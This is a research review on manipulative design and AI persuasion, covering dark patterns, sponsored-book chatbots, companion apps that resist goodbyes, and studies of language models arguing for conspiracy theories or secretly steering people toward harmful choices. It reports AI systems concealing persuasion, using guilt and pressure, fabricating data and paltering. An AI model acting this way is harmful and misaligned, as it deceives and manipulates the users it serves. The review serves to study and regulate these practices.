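Obstruction makes one choice slower or harder than another. For example, a service may let people join with one click but require a phone call to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) mentions services that let people delete an account only from a desktop browser, or only after confirming the request by email.

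False urgency gives people a made-up reason to hurry, such as a countdown that restarts whenever the page reloads. Confirmshaming means wording the option to refuse so that choosing it feels foolish or selfish, as with a button that reads "No, I like paying full price".

False urgency and confirmshaming rely on a message, but defaults and obstruction can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs because they only change what happens when a person does nothing or gives up.

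### What the experiments found

Luguri and Strahilevitz ran two large experiments on samples chosen to represent American consumers. In the first, people answered questions about privacy and were then told they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee. The offer was fictitious, but participants didn't know that.

One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The page recommended accepting and hid the refusal behind "other options", where people had to click a statement that they did not want to protect their data. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, which added screens about identity theft that people had to sit through before they could refuse, and then a confusingly worded question.

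People who saw the mild version were more than twice as likely to accept the plan as those given a plain choice. People who saw the aggressive version were almost four times as likely, though more than half of them still declined. Raising the fee from $2.99 to $8.99 a month made no clear difference to acceptance, which suggests that many who accepted were not weighing the offer at all.

The aggressive version also made people angry, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild version caused no comparable backlash. Real customers, who aren't being paid to finish, would probably leave in larger numbers. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to prefer mild designs, which worked better on people with less education.

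The second experiment tested each design separately. Hiding important information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked best. Loaded language and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Pressure to act now did not increase acceptance, although urgency might work better for something that can sell out, such as concert tickets.

The most effective designs stopped people from understanding the offer or from refusing it. Whoever controls the interface has this power, which is different from the ability to find someone's emotional weaknesses.

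Paying attention may not be enough to resist manipulative design. University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a later study by Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler, Marshini Chetty and Chirag Mahapatra, "Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Dark Patterns?" They built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site. Obstruction, preselection and confusing layouts still led people to give up private information, even when their task was to protect as much of it as they could. The study found that nagging was effective too.

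### Why A/B testing finds a working lever

In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and keeps the one that gets more of the clicks it wants. By repeating these tests, the company can search for a design that influences visitors without knowing in advance what that design will be or why it works.

The search is fast because websites have so many visitors. To detect an improvement of size d four times out of five, at the usual standard of statistical significance, a company needs roughly

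n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

visitors for each version, where p is the share who accept the original offer. If 10% accept and the company wants to detect a rise to 11%, it needs about 14,400 visitors per version. A site with a million visitors a day could test nearly seventy versions daily. About two in seventy useless designs would look like improvements by chance, but the company can test the winners again. Gains also build on one another. Seven successive improvements, each raising acceptance by a tenth of its current level, would nearly double it.

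Testing different versions of an interface works unusually well for small consumer decisions. The company gets immediate feedback because a click is the result it wants. Visitors pay little attention, so they rarely notice that they are being tested. A failed version usually loses one sale without making anyone suspicious of the next version, which different people will see anyway. A persuader trying to change one person's religion has none of these advantages.

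But A/B testing measures a design's average effect on a crowd. In the example, the better design changed the decision of only one visitor in a hundred, so, like the government nudges, it gives little support to the premise that almost everyone has an exploitable weakness. And if the company measures sign-ups but not later cancellations or complaints, the test will rank a misleading page above an honest one whenever the misleading page gets more sign-ups.

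### Chatbots that steer purchases

A chatbot can adapt its sales pitch to each customer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some readers used a search engine, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models.

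| Form of promotion | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

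The accuracy column shows what share of the books each reader named as promoted were actually promoted, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no bias count as zero.

Replacing search with a chatbot made little difference to readers' choices until the chatbot tried to persuade them. With the neutral chatbot, 73% of readers chose an unsponsored book. If persuasion put nobody off the sponsored books, it changed the choice of nearly half the readers who would otherwise have chosen an unsponsored one. This share was much larger than in the petition experiments, and the result was similar for all five models.

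The models praised sponsored books almost every time, but the best predictors of success were caveats about the other books and flat, brief descriptions of them. The models chose these tactics themselves during the conversation, so the link may not be causal. A causal link is plausible, though, because the chatbot was the readers' main source of information and they were told not to look the books up online.

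The chatbot that hid its attempt to persuade beat the neutral one by 14 percentage points, compared with 34 for the chatbot that persuaded openly. It also used less personalisation and treated rival books more fairly. To avoid notice, a persuader may therefore have to give up some effective tactics. The labels were a weak defence, since the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

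After choosing a book, readers could keep it or take $1 in cash. Only 30% to 39% kept the book, although the average one cost $7.40, and in a pilot almost everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. Salvi and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the share who kept their book, and concluded that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But the result would have been the same if readers didn't much mind which popular book they got. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their mind.

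### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

AI companions are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they gain when users stay longer. Users often tell the app when they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets. The share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

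They then tested six popular apps by having GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers checked the replies for emotional manipulation, such as guilt or hints about something the user would miss. They found it in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, had none, so companion chatbots can work without manipulative goodbyes. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

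De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion app for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
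|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective one aroused curiosity. It worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it did not depend on building a relationship first. It also did not make people more likely to want to quit the app, complain about it or see its maker sued. A company that tested all five replies would have little reason to choose the threatening or needy ones.

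But staying in the conversation often meant little. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One reply read, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Many people were just being polite. Those who got the curiosity message stayed for about a minute and a half on average, and they did not expect to enjoy the extra conversation any more than the control group did.

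Some researchers test language models for dark patterns without involving users. *DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models with prompts designed to elicit six kinds, including flattery, attempts to keep the user talking and favouring the developer's own products. Other language models then judged the answers. This method makes it easy to compare how often models produce such replies, but it doesn't measure whether the replies influence users.

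### The legal response

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle a US Federal Trade Commission case. The Commission had accused it of enrolling people in its Prime subscription without their consent and making it hard to cancel. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A few extra minutes of chat or an unneeded e-book would probably not count as significant harm. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, points out that the Act's drafters did not have relationships with chatbots in mind. The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed in September 2026, would prohibit AI companions that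 are accessible to minors from simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission also proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers on any trader's website or app. The EU's Digital Services Act has a similarly worded ban, but it applies only to online platforms and leaves out practices that the EU's older laws on unfair commercial practices and data protection already cover. A blacklist would name designs that are always illegal, and the Commission could add to it without a new law, which matters because companies can invent and test new designs much faster than legislatures can ban them. Fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet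 to take positions.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the power to extend the list but want it to cover offline practices too. The Commission estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including wasted time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users.

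### Clicks and considered beliefs

None of these experiments tried to change a belief that people had considered and cared about. The readers had no reason to oppose the sponsored books, and the people who stayed to hear one more thing from a chatbot had not changed their minds about anything important. Even in the petition experiments, where people held views, a conversation's effect on signing was almost unrelated to its effect on attitudes.

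A fairer test would use an issue on which people already had an opinion, let them look things up and talk to friends, and ask them again some weeks later. These conditions would remove most of what makes small purchases so easy to influence, and the later questioning would show whether the effect lasts on its own. An unwanted subscription can last for years because the company keeps charging the card, but someone talked into a belief can reconsider it whenever the subject comes up.

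## Whether language models persuade by evidence or by exploiting weaknesses

Language models have changed people's minds in many experiments on political opinions, which are more considered than the choice of an e-book. One of the two main explanations is that models supply many relevant facts, and people change their views much as they would after reading a good report. The other is that models exploit weaknesses such as fear, group loyalty and deference to authority.

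The single-flaw argument fits better with the account that models persuade by exploiting weaknesses. If models persuade mostly with facts, the number of biases in the human mind has little to do with how persuasive the models are. But the two accounts can overlap, because a long list of factual claims may sway people who never check them.

### Facts compared with other strategies

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared several strategies directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*. Their three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

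The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Six named an approach:

- give facts and evidence;
- tell stories;
- point out that other people agree;
- appeal to the person's moral values;
- ask about the person's views before arguing, a method called deep canvassing; or
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate.

The eighth described all of these and let the model choose.

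The instruction to give facts worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. The runner-up was about 0.9 points behind, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. Those two methods may work less well in a short text chat, or the models may have carried them out badly, so the result doesn't show that people are immune to them. Facts were the weakest way to get signatures in the petition experiments, so they aren't best for every purpose.

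The team also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, though the uncertainty was very wide (0.05 to 0.99). Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

Training also made the models more persuasive. In one method, a second model learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. This added 2.3 points to the open models' effect and about 0.6 to the commercial models'. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points, and the team estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6.

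The selection method is close to what the single-flaw argument predicts, because it searches for whatever moves people without anyone specifying what that is. It added about 1.15 checkable claims to the open models' conversations, but at 0.3 points per claim, these would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.3 points. The selected replies were probably also better in some way that counting claims doesn't capture.

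More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to give facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first. These conversations contained about 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

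A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the errors are a by-product and don't persuade people. When they told one model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than the same model told to give facts as usual. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

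### What happened when the AI had to slow down

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the main study of AI against human experts, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

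The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and reply time. Without these limits, the AI beat the debaters, who had by then practised against it, by 4.1 points, but under the limits its lead was 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7.

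The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they learned both fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the chat fell by only 6 or 7. One would expect this pattern if the AI's advantage came from information rather than warmth.

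However, slowing the AI down also shortened its messages, gave people more time to think of objections, and made the AI seem more human. The researchers therefore compared 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI. The average number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, and it predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they no longer found a clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

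The coaching result is compatible with this explanation. After practising with the AI, the debaters made 54% more claims, or 1.6 extra claims per conversation, but did not become significantly more persuasive. At the rate of 0.3 points per claim from the earlier experiments, they should have gained about half a point, which is too small for the study to detect.

The AI in these attitude experiments was always instructed to lead with information, so its success can't show that other strategies are weak. An AI that flattered or frightened people might have done better or worse. The human persuaders provide limited evidence about other strategies. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts, but the persuaders chose their own approaches, perhaps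 the ones that suited them.

The donation experiment is harder to interpret. Each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves. But participants also rated it higher than the canvassers for stirring their emotions, making them expect to regret not giving, and building up from small commitments to larger ones. Either the AI used more than facts, or people who felt convinced rated it highly on everything. The researchers mention the second possibility, but the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

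### Whether the technique favours the truth

A persuasion technique is symmetric if it works as well for falsehoods as for truths, as flattery and false urgency do. A demonstration that anyone can repeat is asymmetric, because it is much easier to arrange for a true claim than for a false one. If language models persuade by giving people good evidence, they should be more persuasive when arguing for truths than for falsehoods.

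In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. The result gives some reason for optimism, because many people had assumed that facts could not change these believers' minds.

Later experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a model could strengthen belief in conspiracy theories as well as weaken it. The 3,996 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. Fact-checking software rated about nine in ten of the theories as false and 2% as true. The table shows how far belief moved on a 0-to-100 scale, and what share of the model's claims were false when it argued for the theory.

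| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

The models were allowed to lie, except where GPT-4o was told to be accurate, and they raised belief about as well as they lowered it. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to support it, so belief fell by 14 points. Lying more did not make a model more persuasive. Of the three newer models in the table, Claude had the lowest share of false claims when arguing for a theory and the largest effect, though the models differ in many other ways.

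The instruction to be accurate cut the increase in belief by roughly two thirds and left the model about as good at arguing against the theories. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory but did not, where belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model did support the theory as instructed, its effect was still only 64% of standard GPT-4o's without the accuracy instruction. Persuading people with facts therefore seems to favour true beliefs only when something makes the persuader stick to accurate claims.

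Most of what GPT-4o said in favour of the conspiracy theories was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of those conversations, belief in the theories still rose by 10.7 points with the model without safeguards and by 11.5 points with the standard model. Costello and colleagues describe this as paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

Paltering exploits the way people reason from evidence. Suppose 60% of the relevant facts would support a theory if it were true, and 40% if it were false. Each supporting fact picked at random should then multiply the odds that the theory is true by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Five such facts would raise someone's belief from 50% to 88%. But an advocate with plenty of facts to choose from can find five supporting ones whether or not the theory is true, so hearing them from an advocate should barely change the listener's belief. A listener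 who forgets that the advocate selected the facts could become 88% sure of a false theory without hearing a single false statement.

The conspiracy experiments found some advantages for the truth. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a conspiracy theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Correcting false beliefs was also easy in the short run. After the model had promoted a theory, a second conversation that corrected its false claims cut belief by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation.

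The biggest difference was in what people would say publicly. Participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they would be to share them. After a model argued against a theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After a model argued for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points with every model, and no increase was statistically significant. People may be more careful when their reputation is at stake. A persuader who needs converts to spread the message would therefore have a harder time than the changes in private belief suggest.

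### Whether manipulative tactics add anything

If models worked mainly by exploiting weaknesses, teaching them more ways to do so should make them more persuasive. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical dilemmas about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One group discussed the dilemmas with an assistant that tried to help them. A second group's assistant secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third group's had the same hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics such as charm, guilt and urgency.

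In the personal dilemmas, 42.3% of decisions switched to a harmful option with the plain manipulative assistant and 41.5% with the one that had a list of tactics, compared with 12.8% with the helpful assistant. In the financial dilemmas, the figure was about 60% for both manipulative assistants and either 28% or 36% for the helpful one (the paper gives both numbers). The list therefore made little difference to people's choices, but it may have made the assistant's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial dilemmas, 28.9% of the people who talked to the assistant with the list mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2% for the plain one.

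This doesn't prove that psychological tactics are useless, because the plain assistant could use any tactic and may not have needed a list. A study of this size could also miss a moderate difference. In people's ratings of each option, the list appeared to help the assistant in the financial dilemmas and hinder it in the personal ones. The helpful assistant also steered many people towards the good option, so part of the gap between it and the others reflects the loss of good advice.

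Akbulut and colleagues made a similar comparison with Gemini 3 Pro. One version had a hidden goal and orders not to deceive anyone. The other also had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as fear, guilt and false promises. In conversations about public policy, the second version used such cues in 30.3% of its replies and the first in 8.8%. Both versions changed beliefs more than a set of information cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly from each other.

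In other areas, the manipulative instructions sometimes made the model more persuasive, leading more people to strengthen an existing belief about investments and more to reverse their preference between two food supplements. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging others and casting doubt on the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to fear when someone is already resisting.

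Yeo and colleagues tested their eight deceptive strategies on 602 people, most of whom read ten messages that all used the same strategy. A control group read messages that used only facts. When a message opposed the reader's view, only two of the eight strategies changed opinions significantly more than the facts did. Inventing or cherry-picking data moved opinions in the intended direction 69.7% of the time, and keeping a claim vague while demanding that opponents disprove it did so 57.3% of the time. Emotional manipulation, appeals to social norms and misuse of authority had no clear advantage over facts.

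The most effective deceptive strategy was to imitate evidence. In follow-up interviews with ten people, one participant thought a statistic was "too absurdly high" but still found the situation plausible without the numbers. Others also accepted the general story while doubting its details. A reader who spots a false figure may therefore still believe the claim it was meant to support.

Inventing data worked here but brought no benefit in the political experiments. One likely reason is that a message of under 300 words has room for only a few facts, so a striking invented figure stands out. In the political experiments, the model could already give many facts, and telling it to fabricate barely changed its accuracy. Fabrication probably helps most when true facts are scarce or favour the other side, as with most conspiracy theories. The design may also have weakened the emotional strategies,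 because a single model wrote all the messages, with one message per strategy for each side of a topic.

### Why people argue back less

Some of an AI's advantage may come from how people behave towards it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

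The explanation seems to be that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind. Many participants in pilot studies thought an AI couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed, so they objected less. Objecting is one of the main ways people resist persuasion.

This effect is symmetric, meaning it works in favour of any position the AI takes. It is neither a response to evidence nor one of the weaknesses in the usual lists. It also gives a persuader a reason to admit to being an AI, which is surprising because people usually become more guarded when they know someone wants to persuade them.

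This effect makes the experiment that slowed the AI down harder to interpret. Participants did not know whether their partner was human, but they found the slower AI more human than the fast one. If people argue less with partners they take for machines, slowing the AI could have made them argue more, even apart from any change in the number of facts it gave. Long, rapid messages may also make people argue less, because someone who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes has little time to think of objections.

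### When a long list of facts is itself a cue

The finding that making more claims persuades more people seems to support the evidence account, but it has at least three possible explanations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions all three and says its data can't distinguish between them.

Making more claims might persuade people because each claim adds a little to the case, as evidence should. Or the number of claims alone might make the case look strong to people who don't examine them, like the students with little at stake in Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiments. A third possibility is that with more claims, a person is more likely to hear the one that matters to them.

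The third explanation applies the at-least-one formula to factual claims. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of changing someone's mind, 12 claims would persuade 31% of people and 37 claims would persuade 68%. An AI could achieve this without knowing anything about the person, which might help explain why personal information adds so little. But if the claim that works is true and relevant, the AI has given the person a good reason rather than exploited a flaw, and the person may be better off for having heard it.

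People's inability to recognise false claims counts against the most favourable version of the evidence account. In the study with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

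People may have done more than count claims. It can be reasonable to give some weight to a specific, plausible claim that you can't check, as people do with a doctor's advice or a news report. On this view, language models persuade through people's trust in factual statements. This trust differs from a bias like loss aversion because people need it to learn anything from others, and because checking can expose its misuse. But participants in these experiments often had little chance to check. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, did not let participants leave the browser window.

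According to the elaboration likelihood model, opinions based on cues fade faster than opinions based on arguments, so how long the effects last is another clue. One month after talking to GPT-4o, people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. In the study with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If people had responded mainly to the volume of the AI's claims, its effect might have faded faster than the humans' effect, but it showed no sign of doing so. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because so little of either effect was left.

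### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better test would vary the claims while keeping the length and speed of the messages fixed, because the three explanations would then predict different results. Researchers could give some people a few strong claims and others the same claims plus a dozen weak ones, padding the shorter version with neutral text. They could also ask people in advance which claim they find most convincing, and later show some of them only that claim.

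| Explanation | Adding a dozen weak claims | Showing only the person's top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim adds to the case | Helps little, or backfires | Loses much of the effect |
| The number of claims is a cue | Helps, mainly among people who care little | Loses most of the effect |
| One claim does most of the work | Helps little | Keeps most of the effect |

To compare persuading with facts to exploiting psychological weaknesses, the researchers would also need an AI that uses no facts and relies on emotion, identity or social pressure. It would have to be trained as well for this as the other AI is for giving facts. The selection method of Hackenburg and colleagues could do this by picking the most persuasive of many drafts that contain no checkable claims. This would be a much stronger test than merely prompting a model to tell stories.

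Finally, the models would argue for both true and false answers to questions that experts have settled, and half the participants would be able to look things up. If the false answers were much less persuasive to those participants, the persuasion would have depended on trust that a search can correct. If they were just as persuasive, the models would have found a method that fact-checking doesn't counter, such as paltering or a tactic that doesn't depend on facts. That result would be more worrying, and it would support the single-flaw argument much more strongly than any experiment so far.

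## Individual susceptibility and the search for a person's own lever

Most of the AI persuaders in these experiments used the same instructions with everyone, and they still changed many people's views. The third premise of the single-flaw argument is that a persuader can find the lever that works on a particular person. This ability is useful only if different levers work on different people. If people differ only in how easily they are persuaded, a persuader can use its best lever on everyone.

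### Different levers or different resistance

Suppose a persuader is targeting Ann and Ben and can either frighten them or tell them what everyone else is doing. The table gives each lever's chance of working in two imaginary cases.

| Case | Fear on Ann | Social proof on Ann | Fear on Ben | Social proof on Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is easier to move | 20% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Each has a different lever | 20% | 2% | 4% | 10% |

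Fear works 12% of the time on average in both cases. In the first, it is the better choice for both people, so studying them doesn't help the persuader choose a lever. In the second, frightening Ann and using social proof on Ben raises the persuader's average success from 12% to 15%.

Political arguments seem closer to the first case. In a 2021 draft of *Persuasion in Parallel*, a book published in 2022, Coppock argues that facts and arguments move different groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, even when the groups start far apart. The effects are usually about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and shrink to between a third and a half of that within ten days.

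One of Coppock's examples is a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, in favour of a flat income tax. Among people recruited online, it raised Republicans' support for the tax by 1.13 points on a seven-point scale and Democrats' support by 0.54. Among policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29. Coppock calls such differences mild, though Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats. One article can't show whether Republicans are easier to persuade in general or only by a Republican senator.

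Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about who supports a policy. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republican voters and lowers it among Democrats. A persuader who appeals to identity therefore needs to know which side the target is on, but that is easy to find out.

These results compare large groups, so they could miss differences between individuals. Two Republicans of the same age might respond to different arguments. Still, obvious ways of matching the persuader to the person have worked poorly. *Shared demographic characteristics do not reliably facilitate persuasion in interpersonal conversations* combined eight experiments in which the persuaders were canvassers on doorsteps or untrained people on video calls. Sharing characteristics such as gender made no consistent difference to how persuasive the conversations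 were.

### Matching messages to personality

Microtargeting means using data about a person to choose a message for them. It became notorious through Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the firm's chief executive promoted its supposed success at exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, inferred from people's online behaviour, to sway voters.

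The best-known evidence that this can work comes from advertising. In three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues matched advertisements to people's extraversion or openness to experience. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reports that matched advertisements got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. In one case described by The Psychologist, a puzzle game's usual advertisement promised "intense action", while a version for introverts suggested a puzzle to wind down with after a hard day. Introverts were 1.3 times as likely to click on their version as on the usual one, and 1.2 times as likely to buy the game.

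These are relative increases in rare events. If five people in a thousand click on an ordinary advertisement, a 40% increase means seven in a thousand click. Critics of such field experiments point out that the advertising platform's software decides which users see each advertisement, so the people who saw the matching version may have differed in other ways from those who saw the mismatched one.

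Language models remove much of the work of writing a separate message for each kind of person. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran four studies with 1,788 people for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, and found that messages ChatGPT had fitted to a reader's psychological profile were more influential than messages without that fit. Knowing about the technique may not protect people much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested a pop-up that appeared when a political message matched the reader's personality suspiciously well, and the matching messages were still more persuasive.

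### Two trials of GPT-4 that disagree

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested personalisation on 8,587 Americans. Participants first gave details such as their age, religion, occupation and party. Most then read one message of about 200 words, which GPT-4 had just written to persuade them on one of four issues. Some messages used the reader's real details, some used false details, and some used none. The table shows how much each kind raised support, in percentage points, compared with people who read no message.

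| Issue | Real details | No details | False details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the personalised messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Given the reported uncertainty, any advantage from personalisation is probably no more than about one point. Telling GPT-4 nine things about the reader instead of one made no clear difference either.

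The messages based on false details were half as persuasive as the generic ones, so guessing wrongly about a person can be worse than not guessing. This also makes the advertising results harder to interpret, because a matching advertisement can beat a mismatched one even if it is no better than a good general one.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments for these positions may appeal to most people. GPT-4 may also have written stereotyped messages because it represented groups such as religious Democrats crudely. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz warned against reading too much into the result. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that it did not prove personalisation ineffective and said they expected later experiments to find some advantage.

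*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) did find one. In the study, 900 Americans debated a randomly chosen topic for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents could see six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

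When GPT-4 had personal details about the person it was debating, the odds of that person agreeing more afterward were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no details, with an uncertainty range of 26% to 161%. This means the AI was more persuasive 64.4% of the time when the two were not equally persuasive. GPT-4 had no clear advantage over humans without the details, and having them did not make human opponents more persuasive.

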